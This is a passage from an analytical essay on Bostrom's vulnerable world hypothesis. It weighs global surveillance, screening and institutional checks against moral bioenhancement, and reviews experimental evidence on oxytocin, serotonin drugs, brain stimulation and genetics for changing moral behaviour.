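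Domestic surveillance does little to reduce a state's own incentive to strike first, because the state runs the surveillance. It might even make war worse. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A world authority could ban the weapon and inspect every country, or keep its own arsenal to deter cheating.

Some dangers would require both capacities. If a single release of a virus could kill billions, one country without adequate controls would endanger everybody. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the country is otherwise well governed and refuses the controls only because its constitution protects privacy.

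### What these powers could cost

Bostrom gives no verdict on whether the world should acquire these powers. He says that he will discuss "almost nothing" of the possible downsides because they are already well known, but he lists several later in the paper. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, or allow a majority to impose its views on everyone. Even without punishment, people who know they are being recorded may stop saying anything unusual. Nielsen cites the Stasi, the KGB and the Gulag as reasons to fear the whole idea. Moral progress might also suffer, since freedom tags would have exposed the British artists who travelled on slave ships under false pretences.

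A worldwide tyranny could also last much longer than past ones. Foreign armies or revolts have brought down some tyrants, but a world government with complete surveillance would have no foreign enemies and little to fear from its subjects. Bostrom calls this a single point of failure, because if one bad ideology or interest group captured the government, people might never get to try an alternative. A permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe, whereas humanity could recover from some of the disasters Bostrom wants to prevent. Accepting even a small risk of permanent tyranny to prevent a recoverable disaster could therefore be a mistake.

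Bostrom notes that, under the vulnerable world hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose safety on everyone else would in theory suffice. Madison had objected to a similar idea, warning that a power independent of society is a "precarious security" because it may turn against all parties. But he thought a large federal republic could protect minorities better than a small one, so a Madisonian might accept some kind of world federation, though not an unchecked superpower.

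One reply to these worries is to build the surveillance system but leave most of it switched off. Bostrom thinks waiting until the danger is obvious could be fatal, because the system might take years to build and a dangerous recipe could spread in days. He concedes that a system on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes a warning that it would be hard to dismantle. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. That is possible, but a panicking government might also find the system ready to use.

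A better reply is to divide control of the surveillance system. Under what Bostrom calls *structured transparency*, several independent parties would have to give permission before it could operate, as in the two-person rule, and officials would see only the information they needed. Nielsen wants "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while providing very strong guarantees of liberty. He finds it encouraging that existing systems leave obvious improvements to try, since most have little outside oversight, rarely share the work among bodies with different motives, and often face no effective competition.

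Nielsen is surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the American National Security Agency seem to have done so little harm to individuals with the data they hold. He says Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German. But Apple has no prisons, and it operates in a country with courts and a free press. Its record suggests that a society with good institutions can survive a lot of surveillance, but that offers little reassurance to people who live without such institutions.

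The least intrusive response is to monitor materials and laboratories instead of whole populations. Bostrom himself recommends starting there, for example by tracking important equipment and improving protection for whistleblowers. A few companies that sell DNA are much easier to supervise than eight billion people. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not work for long.

### How much virtue institutions still need

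The payoff table added inspectors and a penalty to an agreement, but somebody has to set these up and pay for them. Each state would rather leave the expense to others, so founding an institution is itself a collective action problem. Einstein's proposed world authority faced this difficulty, and Ostrom's experiments show it on a small scale. Participants gave up some of their own earnings to fine people who had taken too much, although game theory predicts that purely selfish players would never do this.

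Madison accepted the point when he defended the proposed federal courts before Virginia's ratifying convention on 20 June 1788, little more than four months after his essay on rival ambitions. He rejected both the idea that legislators would do all the mischief they could and the hope that they would show "sublime virtue". He relied on the people to have enough virtue and intelligence to choose decent representatives. If they had none, he said, "no theoretical checks—no form of Government, can render us secure". In an essay on *The Federalist*'s account of the judiciary, Stephen Wirls likewise finds that the design of the courts calls for some virtue in judges where the law gives them no guidance.

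The payoff table gives a rough idea of how much virtue is enough. Suppose half of the inspectors take bribes and report nothing. The chance of catching a cheat then falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the average penalty for cheating falls from 3 to 1.5. That is less than the gain of 2, so both states go back to cheating. The agreement survives only if more than two-thirds of the inspectors are honest. Other officials could check the inspectors, but whoever does the final check has to be honest without being checked.

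The governments in this example can be entirely selfish, as long as most of a small group of officials do their jobs and the public cares enough to notice when the arrangement fails and demand repairs. Most people can manage this at least some of the time, and a society can choose its inspectors more carefully than its citizens. A few corrupt clerks at a DNA company might let one dangerous order through, whereas the same number of corrupt people controlling a worldwide surveillance system might take over the world. Their successors would have to resist the same temptation for as long as the system existed.

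## Who would have to change, and by how much

A few hundred inspectors might be enough to sustain an arms agreement, provided that most are honest, but moral education and moral bioenhancement usually aim to change whole populations. Whether they need to reach that many people depends on whether the danger comes from the worst person alive, a few governments or almost everybody. Bostrom expects that changing what people want would give only partial protection unless human nature were re-engineered worldwide, but his reasons differ by type of vulnerability.

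### Halving the number of would-be attackers

Suppose a Type-1 technology has arrived, so that ordinary people can kill on a huge scale, and a programme of moral improvement has removed half of the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom thinks the risk is more likely to fall by 5 or 10 per cent than by half, because nobody knows in advance how destructive the technology will be. A single attacker might be able to kill a million people, a hundred million or everyone. Cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 helps only if the number needed to devastate civilization lies between those figures. If one attacker is enough, 4,000 are still too many, and if it takes 100,000, even 8,000 are too few.

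Bostrom doesn't show his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the number of attackers needed for devastation lies within a range of *k* powers of ten, each equally likely. Halving a number moves it down this scale by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. Halving the residual therefore lowers the chance of devastation by 0.301/*k*, which is about 10 percentage points if *k* is 3 and 5 points if *k* is 6. The table uses a *k* of 6, with the number of attackers needed ranging from one to a million.

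| Would-be attackers | Chance that there are enough of them |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 65% |
| 4,000 | 60% |
| 800 | 48% |
| 80 | 32% |
| 8 | 15% |

To halve the risk, the programme would have to remove about 99 per cent of the residual. In some cases, halving the residual would achieve nothing. The weakest technology on Bostrom's list lets each attacker kill a million people, so 1,200 successful attackers could kill 15 per cent of humanity, his threshold for devastation. If 8,000 people could each succeed, stopping half of them would still leave enough to devastate civilization.

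The even spread over powers of ten is an assumption, made because nobody has measured the real distribution. If there were reason to think the number required was close to the size of the residual, halving the residual would be much more valuable.

With the worst technologies, a single attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the risk depends on whether anyone tries. If *N* people have the means, each has a chance *p* of trying in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

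| People with the means | Yearly chance of an attempt if *p* is one in a million | If *p* is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |

With ten million people able to attack, halving their willingness makes almost no difference to the chance of getting through the year without an attack. It doubles the average wait for the first attempt, but only from about five weeks to about ten. With a million people, the wait grows from one year to two, which might be long enough to finish a vaccine.

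The independence assumption is doubtful because attackers recruit and imitate one another. Bostrom expects a first attack to give other people the idea. For the same average *p*, such clustering makes a year with no attempts more likely, but also makes several attempts more likely in a year that has any.

### Screening people with access

In the top row of the table, halving people's willingness to attack also halves the risk, which is why screening helps most while a technology is new and few people can use it. Employers could then check a few thousand applicants instead of improving eight billion people. Cutting the number of people with access from 10,000 to 5,000 would also halve the risk, even if nobody's character improved.

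Some mistakes in screening are also tolerable. Suppose ten of 10,000 applicants are dangerous, and a check catches nine of them but wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the others. About 200 harmless people would have to find different work. That is unfair to them, but much less unfair than being locked up, as they might be under mass surveillance.

Nobody knows how to build such an accurate check, partly because there are so few cases to learn from. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, Swiss life scientists could point to only one large-scale case of research-related misuse, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for the American army's biodefence laboratory for about twenty years. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the case against him.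 If the FBI was right, a check when he was hired would have had to predict his actions two decades later.

Colleagues may notice changes that a recruiter could not have foreseen. *Unmet Expectations* describes official guidance that life scientists should maintain a "culture of responsibility", which includes watching for risks and seeking help when something seems wrong. The American military's Personnel Reliability Program similarly keeps assessing people who handle nuclear weapons after they start work, and commanders can remove someone for heavy drinking, drug use or mental instability.

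The United States also requires laboratories with dangerous pathogens to assess their staff, and federal agencies vet the staff too. Bostrom sees two gaps. A would-be attacker can look for a job in a country with laxer rules, and the rules mostly protect samples of microbes, although knowledge and techniques are becoming the greater worry.

A check for bad motives won't prevent accidents either. The philosopher Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that many more people might cause an existential catastrophe by mistake than on purpose. In one accident, a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. The staff meant no harm, but they evidently needed better habits or procedures.

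### Different attackers, different motives

Torres imagines a world in which everyone has a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. To want human extinction, a person must be willing to die and must also want everybody else to die. This rules out most governments and most political terrorists, who want to rule or reform the world and therefore need it to exist. Torres is more worried about three kinds of people: loners with a private grudge, radical environmentalists who think nature would be better off without us, and religious believers who expect to bring about the end of the world. (Torres also counts superintelligent AI as a dangerous agent, but no programme for improving people would reach it.)

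There are historical examples of each, though we can only guess whether they would have pressed the button. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 seem to have wanted revenge for bullying. In 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices and demanded that people stop having babies, because he saw children as future pollution. Aum Shinrikyo hoped to start a third world war that only its followers and other spiritually worthy people would survive.

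Some dangerous people don't want to kill anyone. In 2004, after a long zoning dispute, a Colorado welder named Marvin Heemeyer spent over two hours knocking down buildings in his town with a bulldozer he had armoured. The only person who died was Heemeyer, who shot himself, and some residents said he had tried not to hurt anybody. Someone with the same attitude to civilization might try to destroy its power grids. A treatment that made violence against people unbearable could stop the Columbine killers but not this person. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) therefore classifies dangerous people by their aims as well as their motives, and separates those who want to destroy civilization from those who want mass death, an apocalyptic war or extinction.

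These differences create a problem for Persson and Savulescu. In *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017), Torres argues that moral bioenhancement would make some malicious people less of a threat but could make others considerably more dangerous. More sympathy might have stopped the Columbine killers, who hated their schoolmates. But Lee already felt strongly about the suffering of other species, and Heemeyer believed that he had suffered an injustice. Strengthening their altruism and sense of justice could have given them more reason to act.

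If a residual of 1,000 people included 700 who acted out of hatred and 300 who acted for a moral cause, a drug that halved the first group and doubled the second would leave 950. The new group might also be more capable. Torres cites evidence that members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, are mostly well-educated men who are good with technology.

Persson and Savulescu could answer that Lee's sympathies were lopsided, and that a properly enhanced Lee would have cared about his hostages as well as about animals. That seems right, but the treatment would have to widen a fanatic's concern instead of intensifying it. Someone in Lee's position also might not see himself as lacking sympathy for people, because he might think a smaller human population was best for everyone in the long run.

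Torres concludes that moral bioenhancement should either be compulsory or not be available to the public at all. A voluntary scheme does seem to attract the wrong people, since a conscientious activist might want to become kinder but a misanthrope doesn't. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, nevertheless insist that it be voluntary, because they fear that a compulsory programme could lead to totalitarian rule. They want enhancement to make people think further ahead and respect one another's liberty. Volunteers with those traits might vote more wisely, but there would be about as many people willing to destroy civilization (the "apocalyptic residual") as before.

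### Preventing people from joining the residual

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, the astronomer who co-wrote that paper, has since suggested a different way to shrink the residual. He objects to treating it as a fixed list of people, because its members change over time, and asks which experiences turn someone into a person who would destroy civilization. He answers that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of such people, as victims or as believers. He therefore proposes limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing people who have already gone some way towards mass violence, neither of which requires any change to human nature.

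Ćirković names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. As a young astrophysicist, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Years later, despairing of humanity, she invites hostile aliens to invade Earth.

It is a plausible story about one fictional woman, but weak evidence about real attackers. Heemeyer, Lee and the Columbine killers all lived in the United States, and Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who has become a radical environmentalist. Ćirković defines totalitarianism broadly enough to include ideologies as well as governments, so he could count a sect like Aum. But if any murderous ideology counts as totalitarian, his claim becomes almost true by definition.

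Ćirković's proposal doesn't depend on totalitarianism being the main cause, though. Programmes that help people leave violent movements could be useful whatever drew them in. He accepts that some of the residual would remain, but argues that shrinking it would still gain time. The doubled wait for a first attempt supports him, although that wait may be only weeks if millions of people have the means.

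He also points out that an attack may require several people to work together, which strengthens his case. In Bostrom's example, five semi-skilled people could make a pathogen in a year. If willing people met only by chance, halving their number would leave about 1/32 as many possible teams of five, or (½)⁵. Real groups recruit friends and find sympathizers online, so the benefit would be smaller. But persuading one or two members of a small cell to leave may be enough to stop it.

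Ćirković's theory also gives him a reason to worry about Bostrom's surveillance. If policing gradually becomes oppressive, it may produce more people like Ye Wenjie, and governments may respond with still more policing. How much this matters depends on how well the surveillance works. A system that stopped 90 per cent of attacks would have to increase the number of attackers more than tenfold to do net harm, which seems unlikely. But a clumsy system that stopped only a third of attacks would do net harm if it increased the number of attackers by more than half.

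### A few leaders and governments

Most people have no say in whether the great powers fight. The forum post *who shapes global risk* gives the example of the writer's neighbours, who have no influence over whether Pakistan and India fight a nuclear war. Torres also discusses the researcher Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which shifts attention from people who want a catastrophe to those who would be most responsible if one happened.

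With a Type-2a vulnerability, the people who matter may be the leaders of two superpowers or a handful of states, so changing even a few of them could help a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders of the nine nuclear states create a combined risk of war of 1 per cent a year, with one reckless leader accounting for 0.6 percentage points and the other eight for 0.05 each. If the reckless leader became as careful as the rest, the total would fall to 0.45 per cent. That one change would remove more than half of the risk, whereas removing half of the apocalyptic residual might lower the chance of devastation by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

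Bostrom says that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the two rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Neither country fears an attack by the other, so neither has a reason to attack first. Their relationship developed over time, with help from institutions. In 1921, when both claimed the Åland Islands, the League of Nations awarded the islands to Finland, and Sweden accepted the decision.

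A change of heart on one side is not enough if the other side doesn't know about it. A peaceful leader who expects an attack within the hour may still strike first, and her rival may do the same because he fears that she will. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligent AI could create a similar problem. The leading developer might have to choose between releasing a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. If only the leading developer became more cautious, another developer might still release an unsafe system. The others would have to become more cautious too, or be bound by an agreement.

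The number of people who would have to change can also be larger than it looks. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who claims that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch American nuclear weapons extended several levels below the president. Still more officers could physically have launched them without authority. A plan to treat only presidents and prime ministers, like Kenneth Clark's, would have missed all these officers.

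Those officers go through the Personnel Reliability Program, but an American president does not. Countries could choose their leaders more carefully, for instance by requiring candidates to publish medical assessments or letting parties reject people with a record of reckless decisions. A new leader takes over every few years, so selection can work faster than a treatment that helps only once a child has grown up. But a compulsory test would give whoever designed it a say in who may govern. Rakić and Ćirković warn that governments could easily abuse genetic screening for public positions to suppress discontent and critical thought.

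Selecting for the right trait would also be important. Loyalty and cooperativeness within a country may do nothing for peace between countries, and a leader who would do anything for his own people might be the wrong person to control a first-strike weapon. Fabiano's worry about drugs that increase parochialism is most serious here.

### A temptation worth 1 per cent of income

Type-2b vulnerabilities involve the most people, and Bostrom uses an example to ask how much better those people would have to be. In his example, almost everyone can take some action that saves them a fraction *X* of their yearly income, but civilization is devastated if half of the world's population takes it. Hardly anyone takes it when *X* is zero, and more people do as *X* rises. Bostrom suspects that half of humanity would take it at an *X* of 1 per cent or less, which is at most $400 for someone who earns $40,000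 a year.

Suppose that a huge moral campaign makes people twice as altruistic, so that it takes a saving of 2 per cent of their income, rather than 1 per cent, to tempt half of them. The campaign makes a difference only if the action saves them between 1 and 2 per cent. If it saves them 0.5 per cent, civilization would have survived without the campaign, and if it saves them 5 per cent, civilization is devastated anyway. If the saving could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 100 per cent, with each tenfold range equally likely, it would fall between 1 and 2 per cent about one time in ten. By the same arithmetic as before, doubling everyone's altruism helps about as much as halving the residual. Bostrom adds that any such campaign would have to compete with advertisers, religious organizations and others who already want to shape people's values.

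His 1 per cent is a guess, which he supports by pointing to how little most people give to global charities. He acknowledges that people might sacrifice much more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to do good. But if Persson and Savulescu are right about how little responsibility people feel for shared harms, the charity figures may still be a fair guide.

The example also assumes that people decide individually, without a law. If a government put a 6 per cent tax on an action that saves people 5 per cent of their income, people would need only enough concern for others to support the tax. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that a slight increase in benevolence might move society towards more cooperation and so make stronger governance possible. This indirect effect could be much larger than the direct one, but it is harder to estimate.

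Persson and Savulescu, in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, hope for a similar effect on the climate policies of liberal democracies. Fairly few citizens might have to change. If 47 per cent of voters already support a strict climate law, persuading another 4 per cent of voters is enough to pass it. But the same would have to happen in most of the large economies, and not all of them are democracies. China emits more carbon dioxide than any other country, and its climate policy depends much more on a few senior officials than on how much ordinary people care about the future.

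## What biological interventions do to moral behaviour

For more than twenty years, researchers have given volunteers hormones, antidepressants and weak electric currents, then watched how they treated other people. Few were looking for the seemingly modest change that Persson and Savulescu want, which is to make another 4 per cent of voters care about the climate. Many measured how students share small sums of money.

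### Oxytocin and trust

The hormone oxytocin plays a part in childbirth and breastfeeding, and it helps other mammals form attachments. Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, tested whether oxytocin would make men more willing to trust a stranger. In their game, two players start with 12 units of money each. The "investor" can send some or all of his to the "trustee". The experimenters triple whatever he sends, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. If the investor sends all 12, the trustee has 48, and might return 24 to be fair or selfishly keep everything.

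Investors who had sniffed oxytocin sent trustees 9.6 units on average, against 8.1 for those who had sniffed a placebo. The difference was worth about 60 centimes, at 0.40 Swiss francs a unit. Oxytocin made no difference when a random device replaced the trustee, so it did not seem to make men more willing to gamble in general. The evidence was thin, though, because the p-value of 0.029 came from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled it, to just above the usual limit of 0.05.

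Trustees given oxytocin returned no more money than those given the placebo, so the drug made men more trusting without making them more trustworthy. A government whose leaders became more trusting might agree to drop inspections and would then lose heavily if its rival cheated.

By 2015, six studies had failed to repeat even the effect on investors, according to a review cited in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. An earlier experiment had reported that oxytocin had a very large effect on whether people sealed an envelope containing their private information. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) repeated that experiment twice and ruled out an effect that large.

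Many of the follow-up studies were small or had changed the procedure. Kosfeld's players had sat together for a few minutes before the game, while players in later studies often had not. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, Declerck, Boone and colleagues describe a much larger replication from 2020 that tested men with and without such contact. Ernst Fehr, one of the original researchers, worked on it. The team registered its main hypothesis in advance, and the results did not support it.

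Looking through the data afterwards, they noticed that oxytocin seemed to increase trust in men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire and who played without meeting anyone. They advised caution, then tested the pattern properly. In August 2026, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues reported in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* that it had held up in a new sample. But Kroll and colleagues, whose plan Peer Community In Registered Reports had approved in advance, found no sign that a person's usual level of trust made any difference.

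| Trial | Participants | Effect of oxytocin on the money sent |
|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and colleagues | 58 male investors | Up 17% |
| Declerck and colleagues | 677 men | No general effect |
| Kroll and colleagues | 211 people | No effect found; negligible when pooled with data from the 2020 trial |
| Vogt and colleagues | 359 men with low trust | Up about 15% |

Vogt's team also report a pooled increase of 16.9 per cent. That figure adds less than it seems to, because it includes 219 men from an earlier sample, apparently the one in which the pattern first appeared. The new trial is good evidence by itself, but it conflicts with Kroll's result, and nobody yet knows whether the procedures differed in some important way or one of the results arose by chance. The stakes were again low. AlphaGalileo's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* says that each man had 12 euros to invest, so the drug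 led suspicious men to risk at most another euro or two.

A treatment for suspicious people could still be useful if those people commanded missiles, but its effect may depend on a person's history as well as their character. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, reports a trial in which oxytocin increased donations among men who had suffered more adversity as children and reduced them among the others.

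### Loyalty and its victims

The psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues studied who benefits from any goodwill oxytocin produces. In the three experiments of *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (2010), men given oxytocin cooperated more with their own group and were more willing to act against a rival group in defence, but not to attack it for gain. *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* reports five experiments, two of which asked participants whether they would sacrifice one person, from their own group or another, to save several. Across the five, oxytocin increased favouritism toward the participants' own group and, to a lesser extent, hostility to outsiders. In another trial, described in *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders*, 60 men predicted coin tosses and reported their own scores. Those given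 oxytocin lied more to earn money for their group, and lied faster.

Opponents of moral enhancement often cite these results, but most come from the same period and the same kind of small experiment as the trust studies that later failed to replicate. It would be inconsistent to dismiss oxytocin's good effects as unreliable while accepting its bad ones. Some studies also found the opposite. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* mentions one in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders when the two groups were not competing.

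But the underlying danger doesn't depend on oxytocin. Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*, used a game between two pairs that shows how loyalty can backfire. Each player has 2 units and can keep them or give them up for their pair. If one pair has more contributors, both of its members receive 5 units. If the pairs tie, nobody receives anything and the contributors lose their units.

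A hypothetical loyalty drug shows what can go wrong. Each player decides independently and contributes 50% of the time without the drug and 90% of the time with it.

| Who takes the drug | Average per player in pair A | Average per player in pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Pair A only | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Both pairs | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The drug works as its makers promised within each pair, raising the chance that both partners contribute from 25 to 81 per cent. But once both pairs have taken it, they mostly tie, and everyone ends up with less than half of what they had before. Each pair also has a reason to take the drug first, because it gains if the other pair doesn't. Fabiano fears this kind of outcome, and adds that a drug for cooperation would probably make people more willing to accept further modifications.

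Among the 102 men in Cherki's experiment, those whose testosterone rose were more willing to contribute, but receiving oxytocin largely removed this link. The 102 women showed no clear link between testosterone and willingness to contribute. The team had not preregistered the study and had too few participants to detect small effects of this sort.

### Serotonin, prejudice and honesty

Antidepressants such as citalopram increase the action of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave about two dozen volunteers a single dose of citalopram and asked them about moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man in front of a train to save five others. On the drug, they were less willing to approve of direct harm, and they rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game.

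Whether this is moral improvement depends on what it is needed for. Reluctance to harm others would be welcome in a man planning a massacre. But a drug that made people tolerate unfairness might weaken the kind of enforcement that Ostrom's participants paid for themselves. Reluctance to harm the person in front of you is also quite different from giving proper weight to many distant lives, which Persson and Savulescu think people fail to do.

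In a larger experiment in 2015 with real consequences, Crockett's team had volunteers choose how much money to give up to prevent painful electric shocks. Those on a placebo paid an average of 44 pence per shock to spare a stranger, and those on citalopram paid 73 pence. This is one of the largest effects in this literature, but citalopram also raised the amount people paid to spare themselves, from 35 pence to 60. Both groups therefore valued the stranger's pain at about 1.2 times their own. Citalopram seems to have made people dislike pain more, whoever suffered it. Levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, removed the extra concern for the stranger.

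One finding closely resembles the pill that Douglas imagined. Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues (2012), who included Savulescu, gave 36 white volunteers either propranolol, a common heart drug, or a placebo. They then tested the volunteers for unconscious racial bias by measuring how quickly they paired black and white faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. The placebo group showed the usual bias and the propranolol group did not, although the two groups' stated opinions about race were the same. The study was small, and the test predicts behaviour poorly. Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) pooled 492 studies of ways to change scores on such tests and found no good evidence that changing the scores changed what people did.

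Michel Maréchal and colleagues (2017) tested whether electrical stimulation of the brain affects honesty. They asked 145 people to roll dice in private and report the results, which determined their pay, and estimated cheating from the number of improbably lucky reports. A weak current through the right side of the forehead reduced the estimated rate from 37 per cent to 15. In a second experiment with 156 people, the current did not reduce lying for someone else's benefit, so it would presumably not stop a fanatic from lying for his movement.

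Brain stimulation had mixed effects in other experiments. Christian Ruff and colleagues (2013) applied a current to a similar area in about sixty people. It made them share more money when the other player could punish them, but less when nobody could. Olivia Choy and colleagues (2018) stimulated the front of the brain in 81 adults, who then said they would be less likely to commit an assault described to them. But stimulation made no clear difference when they could stick pins in a voodoo doll that stood for someone close to them.

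### Psychedelics and MDMA

Some people hope for more from psychedelic drugs, because one powerful experience may change a person's outlook for months. Thomas Pokorny and colleagues (2017) found that psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, increased emotional empathy in about thirty volunteers but did not change their answers to moral dilemmas. Anthony Gabay and colleagues (2019) gave MDMA (ecstasy) to 20 men playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The drug made them cooperate more with trustworthy partners but not with untrustworthy ones.

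Lasting changes are harder to establish, since almost all participants can tell whether they took a psychedelic. Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris (2018) reported that people with depression felt closer to nature and held less authoritarian views after psilocybin, but only seven patients took it. The journalist Rachel Nuwer has described one former leader of an American white nationalist group who volunteered for an MDMA study in Chicago and came away convinced that love mattered more than anything else. He later renounced white nationalism, but he had already lost his job after activists exposed him, so the drug may not have been the only cause.

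The Aum Shinrikyo sect, by contrast, made its own LSD and gave it to followers during initiations, where the drug seems to have strengthened their devotion to the guru. A drug that makes people more open to a new outlook does not guarantee that the outlook will be good.

### Genes for kindness

Drugs wear off, so those who want a permanent change tend to look to genes. Twin studies find that genes contribute to prosocial traits. Identical twins share almost all of their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary, so researchers estimate the genetic contribution by measuring how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins. When David Cesarini and colleagues (2008) had American and Swedish twins play the trust game, genes accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of the differences in how people behaved. Personality questionnaires usually give higher figures, often around 40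 per cent.

*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that comes from genetic differences. It is a poor guide to how far a trait can change, or how to change it. Height is about 80 per cent heritable, yet South Korean women became about 20 centimetres taller in a century, mainly through better food and health. A trait can also be highly heritable without any particular gene being worth altering.

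Some genes do have a large effect. In 1993 Han Brunner and colleagues described a Dutch family in which several men had a broken copy of the *MAOA* gene. The men had mild intellectual disability and a history of impulsive violence, including arson and attempted rape. Repairing the gene might have spared them and their victims much harm. But the mutation is extremely rare, and repairing it would not change the millions of people who have a working copy but care little about the future.

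For everyone else, researchers can calculate a *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Ted Schwaba and colleagues (2025) combined genetic data from about 600,000 to 1.1 million people for each of five broad personality traits, including agreeableness, which covers kindness and cooperation. Common variants together explained 5 to 9 per cent of the differences among people in each trait. Current scores explain less because they rely on imperfect estimates of each variant's effect.

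Even a score that explained the full 9 per cent would be a poor predictor of an individual's agreeableness. Someone who scored higher than 98 per cent of the population would have about a 74 per cent chance of being more agreeable than average, compared with 50 per cent for someone picked at random. Such scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original data, who have mostly been European. And agreeableness is largely a matter of being pleasant to people one meets, so someone can be kind to their neighbours and still vote against laws that protect future generations.

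### From the laboratory to the missile crew

An experiment in which people risk a few euros may not predict what they would do if a city were at stake. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) played the ultimatum game with villagers in north-east India, some of them for several months' wages. At ordinary stakes people often rejected low offers out of indignation, but at the highest stakes they almost never did. If larger sums of money alone can change behaviour this much, a drug's effect on a 12-euro decision might disappear or become much stronger when someone is warned of incoming missiles. No ethics committee would approve the experiment needed to find out.

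Most of the experiments also lasted only a few hours. Kosfeld's players sniffed oxytocin 50 minutes before the game. A missile officer would need repeated doses for years, and the body often adapts to a drug taken daily. Millions of people already take antidepressants and heart drugs long term, so Neil Levy and colleagues (2014), who included Douglas and Savulescu, suggested studying the moral effects of those drugs.

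Yasmina Molero and colleagues (2015) used Swedish records of about 850,000 people who took serotonin antidepressants to compare the periods when each person was on the drugs with the periods when they were not. Among those aged 15 to 24, convictions for violent crime were 43 per cent more common during treatment, while older people showed no clear difference. People often start treatment when they are at their worst, so the drugs may not have caused the increase. Still, one would not predict these results from Crockett's experiments, in which a single dose made people more reluctant to cause harm.

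The records also contain the best evidence that a drug can improve conduct, because they cover real crimes over a long period. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) followed more than 25,000 Swedes with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The men committed 32 per cent fewer crimes while taking medication than while off it, and the women 41 per cent fewer. But the medication probably works by improving self-control, which would not have stopped the people who spent months preparing the Tokyo sarin attack.

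No experiment described here measured concern for people who do not yet exist, and one result suggests that such concern may be hard to produce. In *Oxytocin increases generosity in humans* (2007), people divided a sum of money with a stranger who could refuse the offer, and those on oxytocin were 80 per cent more generous. Oxytocin had no effect when the stranger had to accept whatever was offered, as future generations must. The classes on meat and ethics described earlier came closer to the effect the argument requires, since they changed what students bought in everyday life.

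### Why defenders are not discouraged

In 2017 Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine reviewed seven drugs and techniques that advocates of moral enhancement had mentioned, including oxytocin and deep brain stimulation, and judged that none worked well enough to be practical. Persson and Savulescu could accept this, since they concluded only that people should look for something better. Researchers have hardly begun to look, because companies develop drugs to treat diseases and no regulator regards indifference to future generations as a disease. Doctors already used most of the drugs in these experiments for something else.

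Defenders of moral enhancement can point to obesity drugs as a precedent. For decades these drugs were weak or dangerous, and many people thought overeating was a failure of will that no drug could fix. In a 2021 trial of nearly 2,000 adults, those on semaglutide lost an average of 15 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, mainly because they wanted less food. So a drug can safely weaken a powerful evolved motive in most people who take it, at least while they keep taking it. But obesity researchers knew which gut hormone to imitate and could measure progress by weighing people. Nobody knows of a comparable hormone for caring about strangers, and questionnaires are a less reliable measure than weight because people can fake their answers.

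Fabiano offers a more general defence, arguing that we would have to be unreasonably certain that ordinary politics can cope with dramatically new risks to rely only on traditional moral progress. This is a good reason to fund research, but it doesn't give us reason to expect the research to succeed.

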